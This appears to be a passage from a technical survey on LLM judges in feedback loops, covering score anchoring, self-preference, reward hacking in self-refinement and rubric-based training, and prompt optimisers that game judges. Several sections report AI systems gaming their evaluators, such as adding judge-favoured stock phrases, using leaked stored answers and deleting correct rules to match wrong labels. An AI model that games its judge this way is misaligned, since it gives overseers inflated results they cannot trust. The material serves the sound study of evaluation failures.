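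Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when shown this history. The average drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their pass rates fell by 14 and 22 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B was hardly affected. When GPT-4.1 judged one text, an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, which suggests that it reacted mainly to the history of failure. On another text, the earlier score did make a difference. The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number, and it didn't test earlier scores above the pass mark.

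In a loop, this would keep a judge's scores low for a while after a revision had fixed the problem. The system would then revise a sound answer again and risk breaking it. Selection would suffer too, because earlier scores would affect every version except the first. An excellent third draft could lose to a mediocre first draft for that reason alone. In a real loop, though, the earlier score is some evidence of the quality of a lightly revised text, so some influence could be reasonable.

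Showing a judge an earlier verdict can also make it less likely to correct an error. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge 222 business messages that another model had put in the wrong category. It corrected 21.6% when it judged them without seeing the wrong label, but only 11.3% when it saw the label. On 219 other messages, showing it a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

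Telling the judge to ignore the history had mixed results. It eliminated the average loss of accuracy on those 219 messages, but on the one text where Kapetanovic and colleagues tested it with numerical scores, the drop was slightly larger with the instruction than without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased that drop by almost half. Leaving earlier scores and verdicts out of the judge's prompt is more reliable, and the system can still keep them in its records.

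## Revising and training on verdicts from the same model

In Kim's loop, Gemini wrote the tables and also judged them. When one model does both jobs, any preference it has can affect both its writing and its scores. Suppose a model tends to end paragraphs of a report with a confident summary and, as a judge, gives higher scores to reports that have them. When it adds one, the score rises, and the next revision starts from that draft and adds another.

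This can happen without the judge's preference getting stronger, because each extra unit of a favoured feature raises the score, as in the earlier model of bias. By contrast, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant error, which adds the same amount to every score, can't make a judge's scores rise while an independent measure falls.

A widening gap between the two therefore suggests that the system has moved towards something the judge overrates. Another model might overrate the same thing, so the gap doesn't prove self-preference. Not all judges favour their own answers. In one-off tests of 20 models, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 favoured their own answers and 9 marked them down. Judges that do favour their own answers may do so partly because they recognise them. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025)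 reports a correlation of 0.63 between judges' recognition of their own answers and their preference for them, in cases where that preference was harmful.

### Essays revised for their own judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with human ratings in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One instance of GPT-3.5 scored an essay and suggested improvements, and another rewrote it, for five rounds. Both instances had the same scoring guide as a team of 23 human annotators. It covered grammar, depth, detail and style, with an overall score from 1 to 10. Three annotators rated each version, and no annotator saw two versions from the same sequence.

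The judge and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the revised essays much higher than the annotators did. In the last round, the annotators' scores fell while the judge's levelled off. Grammar was the only quality that kept improving according to both.

A preference for its own writing can't fully explain GPT-3.5's high scores. When Pan and colleagues had the same model score each version without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the model's scores and the human scores also depended on how much history the writer and the judge were given. It appeared when both had one earlier round and was larger when both had three. When one had more history than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though with 23 essays a real gap could easily have gone undetected.

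Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the scoring guide in the same way. A judge that can see its own advice may also give credit for following it. In the previous section's anchoring experiment, a history of failing scores lowered new scores, so the effect of a history probably depends on what it contains. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, and the human scores for its output rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues always used the same model as writer and judge, so their experiment doesn't show how much that mattered.

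### Translations over ten rounds

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) directly measured how the error grows. They defined self-bias as the average difference between the score a model gives its own output and the output's true quality. For up to ten rounds, they had models revise translations, maths solutions and sentences built from required words, keeping a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

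Translations were scored from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect one. Most of the measurements relied on BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a correct one. As a check, a graduate student rated 50 Yoruba–English translations from each of three models before revision and again after ten rounds. The bias against those ratings grew for all three:

| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds |
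|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student's ratings showed no measurable improvement in the translations. One source sentence described four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 translated it as four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this −11. After two revisions, the translation still described four non-diabetic rats developing diabetes. The human rater still scored it −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

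The translations did become more fluent, according to a separate automatic measure. Similarly, a report with citations could become easier to read with each round of revision while its errors about the sources remained.

Some of the growth in bias would occur even without self-preference. Because the loop kept only revisions with higher scores, it also kept scores that were high by chance, as in the selection model earlier. In an experiment where models chose the best of their own candidate translations, the bias for Llama 2 7B rose from 8.8 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. Noise alone would have produced some of that increase too.

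Xu and colleagues came closer to isolating self-preference with a test that involved no selection. They took 100 translations from a separate system and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase them. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. After paraphrasing, the bias increased for all three models, mainly because quality fell while the models scored the paraphrases higher. No model judged another's paraphrases, so the models may still have been rewarding a style that other judges would also score highly.

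### Reusing a model's own text is not enough

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that when models were trained repeatedly on their own outputs, their traits usually stayed the same or faded. Where a trait did grow, the outputs tended to deteriorate as well, and changing the random seed generally removed the effect. This suggests that repeated self-training does not usually increase self-preference just because the model learns from its own writing.

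The paper also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. Restarting from the original model in each DPO cycle eliminated the growth. However, the paper warns that a trait can easily grow if developers repeatedly update a model on feedback that rewards it. A judge that favours the trait gives such feedback, so its verdicts are a more likely cause of growth than the reuse of the model's text.

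### ConsJudge and the value of a correct answer

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judge as A Judge*, trained a judge partly on its own judgements and then used it to train a RAG model. Their method, ConsJudge, works in four steps:

1. Several language models answer a question. The judge sees their answers and the correct one, picks the best and the worst, and explains why. It does this eight times, using different combinations of four criteria: hallucination, completeness, coherence and agreement in meaning with the correct answer.
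2. An embedding model turns each written judgement into a vector eᵢ. The consistency score of a judgement is its average similarity to all k judgements, Sᵢ = (1/k) Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ).
3. DPO trains the judge to prefer the judgement with the highest consistency score to the one with the lowest.
4. The RAG model writes several answers to each training question, some with retrieved documents and some without. The trained judge picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the RAG model on those pairs.

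Since consistent judgements can share the same error, the correct answer in the prompt is what connects the judge to the truth.

The gain was largest when the judge and the RAG model both started from Llama 3 8B. The table compares RAG models trained with three rewards: simple automatic measures, verdicts from the original Llama judge, and verdicts from its ConsJudge version. The figures in the first and third rows are averages calculated from the published scores.

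| How the result was measured | Simple measures | Original judge | ConsJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on three question sets | 57.6 | 54.9 | 58.2 |
| String matching on one set | 41.6 | 40.7 | 42.4 |
| GLM-4-plus scores on two sets | 83.7 | 88.2 | 88.6 |
| Average of all six sets | 63.6 | 63.6 | 65.7 |

Most of the improvement over the original judge was in accuracy. Only 0.3 points of it came from the scores given by GLM-4-plus, another LLM judge, so a style that appeals to language models is unlikely to explain the improvement. That explanation is harder to rule out for the advantage over simple measures, because nearly four-fifths of that advantage came from the two datasets that GLM-4-plus graded. With a smaller RAG model, MiniCPM 2.4B, ConsJudge beat the original judges by only 0.2 and 0.8 points on average.

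The same base model can thus write and judge answers without ruining training, at least when the judge has the correct answer. To see how much the correct answer mattered, Liu and colleagues had ConsJudge choose among answers from untrained RAG models. Without the correct answer, its accuracy fell from 52.3% to 41.1% for the Llama judge and from 53.6% to 46.6% for one based on Qwen2.5 14B. They didn't train a RAG model on the verdicts made without the correct answer.

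A team could use this method if it had correct answers for a set of training questions, even without any for its users' questions. But the judge was never given the retrieved documents, so the training rewarded agreement with the correct answer, not groundedness.

### Self-play without a correct answer

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), which Kim cites alongside the essay experiment, studied what can happen when the judge has no correct answer to check against. Qwen3 4B wrote four answers to each school arithmetic problem and judged whether each was right. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. After two rounds, a program checked its answers to 1,319 test problems against the correct ones, which the model had not seen as writer or judge.

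The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than before, with a clean structure and wrong arithmetic.

To check that the judge had caused the rise, Zhou repeated the training with a reward based on the correct answers. The judge's acceptance rate did not inflate, and accuracy rose by three percentage points. This gain was small for a perfect reward, so the set-up left little room for learning. The flat accuracy when training used the judge's reward is therefore weaker evidence against the judge than the rise in accepted errors.

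The judge was also far too lenient before any training. If a is the share of correct answers, w the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, its acceptance rate exceeds accuracy by

gap = (1 − a)w − am

At the start, a was 0.209, w was 0.651 and m was about 0.036, which gives a gap of 0.51. Training raised w and left a almost unchanged, and the gap grew to about 0.74. The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, so this kind of inflation is always small for a system that is nearly always right.

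Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the writer from reasoning before it answered. With reasoning, the writer started at about 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 0.086. The results also varied between runs, with acceptance inflating in three of five when Gemma 3 12B was both writer and judge. For RAG, the danger is likely to be greatest when questions are difficult or retrieval often fails, because more answers are then wrong.

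### Training on lists of criteria

Long reports have no single correct answer, so researchers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to mark one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, without retrieval, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. As a stronger check, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same criteria throughout training.

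Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of the judge's newly met criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also differed by judge. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

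The most common error, about a third of the total, was passing a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one of them. GPT-4o made a similar mistake when it graded citation support at TREC.

Even with a more accurate judge, training made answers more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they compared answers using the criteria, but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without them. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the criteria caused this, since most rewarded answers for including something and did not penalise errors or excess. Nugget coverage has the same weakness if a RAG team uses it as the only reward.

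### A research model trained on retrieved evidence

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest success on a task close to RAG. Its model, built from Qwen3 8B, searches the web and scientific papers and writes long answers with citations. The model was first trained on about 16,000 examples generated by GPT-5. In the reinforcement learning that followed, GPT-4.1 wrote criteria for most questions after reading documents retrieved for each one, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers against those criteria.

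| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (cited scientific answers) | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA (scientific questions) | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearchBench (general reports) | 39.0 | 45.4 |

People wrote or checked the criteria in these benchmarks, so the gains don't depend on the criteria used in training. But language models still apply the benchmark criteria, and they could share some of the training judge's errors. Short factual questions are a stricter test because they have known answers. DR Tulu's average accuracy on three sets of such questions rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, although the reinforcement learning had used only long-form questions.

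In a further test on 47 questions about genetic diseases, written with medical experts, DR Tulu outperformed Qwen3 8B given the same search tools on every measure. DR Tulu had also learned from GPT-5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge.

Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward did not always go with better benchmark results, so even here the judge's scores were not enough to choose the best version of the model.

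### Judges from another model family

Using a judge from another family didn't prevent the failures above, since the Qwen model learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini, which is unrelated to it. It is still an obvious precaution against self-preference, and Kim cites evidence that models are on average more useful for checking answers from other families than from their own. GPT-OSS-120B comes from the same company as GPT-4o-mini and did much better, probably because it was more accurate. On answers from before training, it agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini on medical questions and 76% on science.

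Zhou found that judges often accepted errors produced for a different judge. After Qwen was trained on its own verdicts, a Gemma judge accepted 92% of its wrong answers, up from 76%, and a Llama judge accepted 57%, up from 48%. Training on the Llama judge's verdicts instead still left the acceptance rate 40 percentage points above accuracy.

Requiring judges from different model families to agree didn't stop wrong answers from getting through either. When Zhou rewarded only answers that Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%. Wrong answers also passed a larger Qwen judge more often, even though it wasn't used in training.

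By contrast, DR Tulu improved even when Qwen3 8B, its own base model, wrote the criteria and scored the answers. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, its average on the four benchmarks had risen by 3.9 points, compared with 5.1 with the GPT models. (Shao and colleagues give 4.4 and 5.7, but their starting average doesn't match the four scores.) With the Qwen judge, DR Tulu gained 13.0 points on ScholarQA-CS2, which grades citations among other things, and between 0.1 and 1.6 on each of the other benchmarks. The gains with the GPT judge at that stage were also concentrated on ScholarQA-CS2.

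### Evidence that does not come from the answer

Accurate outside information made a clearer difference. Xu and colleagues replaced the models' feedback on their own translations with reports from a tool with access to the correct translation. The reports gave the location, type and severity of each error but not the correction. BLEURT scores then improved for all three models tested, and the human score for the sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −1 after two revisions.

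For reports, Shao and colleagues compared fixed criteria written with and without search results. These runs started from an earlier version of DR Tulu and lasted 500 steps:

| Criteria used as the reward | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| The same general criteria for every question | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
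| Written for each question without search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
| Written for each question after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

All three kinds of criteria raised the first score. Criteria written without a search lowered the other three scores, while those written after a search roughly preserved two of them. The training questions in these runs were all scientific, which may explain why performance on other topics didn't improve.

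A judge can also gain some independence by working out its own answer. In Zhou's arithmetic test, a judge told to recompute the result before deciding still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown, it accepted only 1.2%. A judge that solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer also worked as a training reward. Across three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though accuracy stayed flat.

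This depends on the judge being able to solve the task. Qwen3 4B solved 93% of the arithmetic problems when allowed to reason. On programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter judge did better when it wrote its own solution first, but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge did worse.

For short factual questions, a RAG judge could use the same method by answering from the retrieved passages before it sees the system's answer. Long reports have no exact answer to match, and Zhou leaves that case to future work.

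### Changing the criteria during training

DR Tulu's criteria also changed as the model learned. At each step, GPT-4.1 read several new answers to a question, and the searches behind them, and wrote further criteria. Some rewarded useful information that the existing criteria missed, and others penalised tricks such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision. The system dropped any criterion on which all answers scored the same and kept those with the most varied scores.

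This method improved average benchmark performance by up to two points over fixed criteria written after a search, and its advantage grew during training. But it can only remove tricks that GPT-4.1 recognises. Keeping the criteria whose scores vary most doesn't guarantee accuracy, because scores that the judge gives almost at random would also vary.

Another option is to stop training before the damage accumulates, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the criteria in its prompt, and the signal is how much the probability it assigns to those answers falls when the criteria are removed. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. Across their four training runs, the signal correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and reached its best value within 100 steps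 of the panel's peak. The training judge's own score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it gave no warning with GPT-4o-mini. The signal can't detect faults the criteria don't cover, because it measures only how closely the answers the model writes without the criteria resemble those it writes with them.

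## Optimising prompts against a judge in contract review

A judge's preferences can also end up in a system's instructions. A prompt optimiser is a language model that rewrites another model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Anyone can read the new prompt, unlike retrained parameters, but one bad sentence in it can affect every later answer.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running such optimisers in production, mostly on agents that check contracts against company policy. The agents review documents supplied to them, and Wahi does not describe them as retrieving any. The results are therefore relevant to how a RAG system uses retrieved passages, but not to how it finds them.

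### The loop and its ten test suites

Wahi's loop, PROCTOR, works in rounds:

1. An orchestrating agent runs the current prompt on a set of training cases.
2. A model called the Critic reads the failed cases and diagnoses the cause.
3. Another model, the Optimizer, drafts a small edit to the prompt.
4. A program checks the edit against fixed rules, and then a third model, the Teacher, grades its wording.
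5. If the edit passes both, the orchestrator applies it and runs the cases again. It keeps the edit if the pass rate is at least as high as before.

The loop stops after three rounds without improvement.

The ten test suites are small. One has 100 cases of contract redlining (proposing edits to a contract), another has 47 cases of contract analysis, and seven on compliance policy have between 9 and 19 cases each. The last has 54 software directories.

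Each compliance case contains a contract clause, a human reviewer's decision on whether the clause breaks the policy, the words the reviewer flagged, and the reviewer's reason. The agent's decision must match the reviewer's, and its quotation must overlap enough with the flagged words. An LLM judge then decides whether the agent's reason is equivalent to the reviewer's. In the two larger contract suites, a judge compares the agent's free-form output with a written statement of what the output should contain.

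These judges therefore have a reference answer. LLM judges agree with people most when they have one, but it helps only if it is correct.

### Correct rules deleted to match a wrong label

A data pipeline converted the reviewers' feedback into labels. It labelled a case compliant whenever a particular string was missing from the record's metadata, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation.

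One agreement lacked tax clauses required in its jurisdiction, but the pipeline had labelled it compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then treated the correct report as an error and removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

The label was wrong because of a bug in the software that produced it. The judge applied the label correctly, so a more accurate judge would have made the same decision. In a one-off evaluation, the bug would have lowered the agent's score on one agreement, but here it led the loop to remove the agent's instructions for checking tax clauses, so the agent lacked them for every later contract. Wahi doesn't report how many labels the bug inverted or how many violations the edited agent missed.

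A RAG system could lose correct behaviour in the same way if the team's answer key were out of date. An agent that correctly reported a new refund policy from its retrieved passages would fail the test, and the optimiser might instruct it to rely on those passages less.

### Stock phrases for the judge of reasons

The judge that compared reasons was too strict about wording. In one case, the agent and the reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement. The agent objected because the contractor didn't control the outcome, while the reviewer objected because the target belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase.

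The optimiser raised the pass rate for reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by exploiting an error in this judge. It instructed the agent to begin every reason with stock wording full of the terms the judge favoured. The agent became no more precise at identifying defects.

The size of the real effect is uncertain. Precision at finding defects does not measure how good the reasons are, and Wahi reports no human grades of the reasons before and after the change. Some of the increase may have come from the judge passing sound reasons that it had wrongly failed before.

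The two percentages also don't seem to cover the same cases. In a suite of 19 cases or fewer, a pass rate of 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and a rate of 80.0% is only possible if the number of cases is divisible by five. Unless Wahi pooled several suites, the number of cases scored must have changed between the two measurements.

### An empty scoring guide that won

Wahi also ran a loop to optimise the prompt of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability. The aim was to bring the judge's ratings closer to reference scores. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without the expected fields, and the program that read its output silently recorded a 3 for every quality.

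The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop chose the empty prompt over competing prompts that worked. Suppose, for example, that the correct ratings of four projects are 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that rates them 4, 4, 4 and 5 identifies the best project, but its mean error is 1.25. Recording 3 for all four gives a mean error of only 0.5, although those scores can't distinguish the best project from the worst.

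The software was at fault here, because the judge was no longer producing usable scores. A RAG evaluation script has the same weakness if it records a default grade whenever it can't read the judge's verdict. Counting unreadable verdicts separately as errors would prevent an optimiser from gaining by causing them.

### The four classes of failure

Wahi groups the failures by where the error begins. The paper counts eleven, although it describes twelve:

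| Class | Failures |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | Rating tidy work too highly despite serious defects; treating a cosmetic fault as worse than a serious one; failing sound reasons for their wording; choosing a score before giving reasons |
| Software and metrics | Recording default scores for unreadable output; crashing on correct answers in an unexpected format; failing correct quotations that overlap too little with the reviewer's |
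| Wrong labels | Inverted labels; an expected answer that no sensible analysis could produce |
| Reward hacking | Using stored answers; copying the judge's preferred wording; tuning a judge to a small sample |

Some judge errors were severe. A judge gave 4 out of 5 to a software library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge praised this error handling as defensive. In a compliance case, the agent flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, and the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon instead.

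The quotation problem can arise without an LLM judge, because a program compares the agent's quotation with the reviewer's. It divides the number of distinct words the two quotations share by the number that appear in either, and requires a score of at least 0.5. If the reviewer marks 40 different words and the agent quotes only the 15 that matter, the score is 15/40, or 0.375, and the agent fails. An optimiser could get the agent to pass by making it quote more than a reader needs.

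In early runs where agents could reach stored answers, they scored 100% on six suites, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% without that access.

### Separate roles and checks the judge cannot overrule

Wahi's main safeguard is that no model can both propose a change and apply it. Only the orchestrator can run tests or alter the prompt. The Critic may not suggest wording, so that it doesn't produce a false diagnosis to justify a particular edit. The Optimizer can't test its own edits, and the Teacher can reject an edit but not write one.

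The fixed checks run before the Teacher reviews an edit, and the Teacher's approval cannot override them. They reject an edit that adds more than one example or changes more than two instructions, although the second limit rises to five when the Critic finds that the prompt needs restructuring. They also reject any edit that changes the required output format or tells the agent to open files, search or run commands. A RAG team would have to adapt that last rule because its system needs to search.

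Wahi gives the Teacher limited authority because the Teacher is also an LLM judge, and the text it reads is written to win its approval. The Optimizer can revise a rejected edit up to three times, and it retains the Teacher's objections. Wahi acknowledges that a later draft may therefore be better, or may only be more likely to be approved by the Teacher.

The Teacher still makes decisions that a simple program can't, such as judging where a rule came from. A rule about a 12-month limit may come from a published standard, or the Optimizer may have inferred it from three failed cases that happened to exceed 12 months. The wording could be identical, but only a rule based on the standard is likely to remain correct on new contracts.

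The loop also uses a *held-out set* of cases withheld from the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher. The orchestrator records only the overall pass rate on this set, which can reveal edits that memorise the training cases but not a bias that affects both sets. Stock phrases that raise the judge's scores on training cases will also raise them on new ones, and new cases from a faulty data pipeline can have the same wrong labels. Wahi also skips the held-out set for suites with fewer than 20 cases, which excludes all seven compliance suites.

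The remaining safeguard was accidental. One of the 47 cases in the suite required the agent to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, so an agent that passed the case had probably got the answer some other way. An honest agent can therefore score at most 46/47, or about 98%. Wahi now recommends adding such cases deliberately and investigating any perfect score.

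Impossible cases can detect leaked answers even when nobody knows how the answers leaked. They would not have detected the deleted tax rules or the stock phrases, because neither change helps an agent pass an impossible case. A team would also need to keep these cases out of the Critic's feedback, or the loop could treat the agent's correct decision not to flag a full stop as a mistake and try to fix it.

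### Thirteen rejections and one larger test

Over about fifty rounds on the ten suites, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversions:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring guide | 1 |
| An agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

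The Teacher had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate. One cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%, which would be a drop from eight passes to three in the nine-case suite. Rerunning the cases revealed these drops, which the Teacher had missed when reading the edits. But this check depends on the judge and the labels. Stock phrases that raised the score given for reasons would have passed it, and so would deleting the tax rules wherever the labels were wrong.

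The total of 13 overstates how many harmful changes the automatic safeguards stopped. Both rejections for too many examples happened because Wahi's instructions to the Optimizer allowed three examples while the program allowed only one. The total also includes the placeholder, but Wahi writes elsewhere in the paper that only a human audit caught it.

The best evidence of real improvement comes from the 100-case suite. Optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi thinks gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence. But they amount to nine more passes in training and only two in the held-out set, and re-running an unchanged suite often changed the result by one case. An LLM judge graded both sets, so the gains suggest that the judge's higher scores carry over to new contracts, but not that a lawyer would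 prefer the new output.

More held-out cases would help, but they would add to the testing, which used about 45 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) in this run. The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000. No safeguard rejected anything during the run.

The report has one author, and its systems all use one family of models and run on internal infrastructure that outsiders can't inspect. The pass rates come from single runs. The report has no comparison arm, such as the same loop without the safeguards, so readers can't tell how many bad edits would have survived without them. The stock-phrase and deleted-rule cases are good evidence that these failures can happen but weak evidence of how often they do. Wahi (2026) acknowledges in a follow-up paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, that the cases don't provide a controlled estimate of how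 quality changes as optimisation continues.

### Do wrong labels usually do this much damage?

A controlled experiment found much less harm from wrong labels. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) optimised prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, and gave the optimiser wrong answers in some runs. Accuracy didn't fall significantly on any task. Most conditions had 30 runs when the optimiser accepted every new prompt, but only five when it tested new prompts before accepting them, so the experiment could have missed smaller losses.

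Melcer and colleagues think their optimiser mostly learned general advice, such as reasoning step by step, which doesn't depend on the answer to a particular question. Their starting prompts were also about a sentence long and had no specialised rules to remove. Wahi's agent had correct tax rules in its prompt, and the faulty pipeline always erred towards "compliant", which consistently rewarded the optimiser for removing those rules.

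Wrong labels may do more damage when a loop uses them to choose between prompts. In an exploratory test with five runs per condition, wrong labels in the selection set lowered accuracy on arithmetic for one of the two methods, with no significant loss on the other tasks. Wahi's loop uses its labels both to suggest edits and to decide whether to keep them.

The same paper describes how a judge's mistake became an instruction. In the logic puzzles, the model had to work out who was lying, and sometimes the correct answer was "unknown". A judge wrongly said that one of these "unknown" puzzles had a definite answer. The feedback generalised this into a claim that such puzzles always have one, and the new prompt told the model almost never to answer "unknown". Accuracy on the test questions rose because the model had been giving that answer far too often.

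This error would be hard to detect in a RAG system because it improves the true score on the test set. If most test questions have answers in the document collection, an instruction never to reply "the documents do not say" could raise accuracy. The same instruction would make the system more likely to invent answers when users ask questions the documents don't cover.

Results also differ on how long optimisation can safely continue. Melcer and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting after ten passes through their training data, while *STEVE* (2026) reports that repeated optimisation on failed cases alone eventually made performance worse. *STEVE* limits the damage by rejecting candidates that perform worse than the current prompt. Wahi's Critic also normally works from failed cases. In a follow-up on the logic puzzles, Melcer and colleagues found no significant benefit from testing a single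 candidate before accepting it, but a clear benefit from choosing among five, whereas Wahi's loop tests one edit at a time.

### Tests with other judges and with people

Limits on edits, like Wahi's, seem to reduce gaming slightly but also lower performance. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, optimised 148 difficult prompts from IFEval, where a program checks the result. One optimiser, TextGrad, changed a request for "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", which made the check easier to pass but wasn't what the user had asked for. An LLM judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for gaming of this kind, compared with 37% for PrefPO. Telling PrefPO to make only minimal changes reduced its share to 31%, but the share of prompts that passed all 20 trials also fell, from 82.4% to 75.7%.

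The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so the absolute rates are probably too high. Singhal and colleagues had people rate how readable and maintainable some of the prompts were, but nobody checked the judge's findings on gaming.

Scoring optimised prompts with a second judge can show whether a gain depends on the judge used for tuning. Elganayni tuned prompts for four models on Swiss law exam questions, then tested them on 2,541 new questions using a lenient judge and a strict one. Every prompt tuned on a single judge's feedback improved the scores from both judges, including the judge not used to tune it. A prompt tuned on the lowest score from a panel of judges did worse, gaining 1.0 point from the lenient judge and losing 0.8 from the strict one. Prompts tuned on the lenient judge's feedback scored higher than those tuned on the strict judge's in seven of eight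 comparisons, even though the strict judge scored four of the eight.

Strict feedback tended to produce narrow rules. For example, one prompt told the model which articles of the criminal code to ignore in a defamation case, which is the kind of rule Wahi's Teacher is supposed to reject. The researchers reviewed the ten questions with the largest gains and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible, so the higher scores probably reflect some real improvement. But the ten new answers were also all longer, and both judges could favour longer answers. The experiment did not use retrieval or systematic human grading.

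*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) contains the controlled test closest to RAG. Its optimiser has an LLM judge compare the answers from two prompts and uses the results to find the prompt that beats the most others. The researchers tested it on MS MARCO, a collection of questions from web searches, with Llama 3.3 70B as both the optimiser's judge and the final grader. To check for circularity, they had other models regrade a sample of the answers. On a 1 to 5 scale, the optimiser beat a rival method by 0.18 points in Llama's grades, and by 0.09 to 0.20 points in those of four judges from other model families.

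Wu and colleagues also asked ten people to compare 20 pairs of answers, without telling them which method had produced each answer. On average, 87% of the raters preferred the answer that Llama had scored higher. This makes it less likely that the gain came only from a bias in Llama's scoring, although the sample is small and includes only pairs that Llama had scored differently.

The effect of the judge's accuracy was measurable on reasoning tasks with known answers. When two prompts gave different answers to a geometry problem, the Llama judge preferred the correct one only 59% of the time, and the search chose a prompt ranked around sixth to eighth out of 20. With a simulated judge that always preferred the more accurate prompt, the search found the best one by the fourth round.

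For MS MARCO, the human raters compared answers from two optimisers rather than from successive rounds, so their preferences can't show whether quality stalled while the judge's scores kept rising. The criteria were accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. Nobody checked whether the retrieved passages supported the answers, so a prompt that made answers sound more complete by adding unsupported claims could have done well.

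## Writing judge-approved answers back into the retrieval store

Some systems save judge-approved answers in the search index or in an agent's memory, a store that the agent searches before each new task. Unlike revising answers, training models or rewriting prompts, this adds to the material the system searches, so it can retrieve a saved answer as evidence for a later one. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that one bad entry can pollute the store for many later steps, because what an agent stores shapes its later decisions, which determine what it stores next.

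### One false claim over three rounds

Suppose a shop's returns policy reads "Customers may return unused items within 30 days", and no other document covers opened items.

1. A customer asks about returns. The system replies that customers have 30 days to return an item, opened or not, and cites the policy. The judge has the policy and could catch the addition, but it passes the answer because the policy supports half of it. The system saves the answer.
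2. Another customer asks about returning an opened blender. The retriever finds the saved answer, which matches this question better than the policy does. The system says yes and cites the saved answer. The judge finds a passage that fully supports the reply and passes it, and the system saves this reply too.
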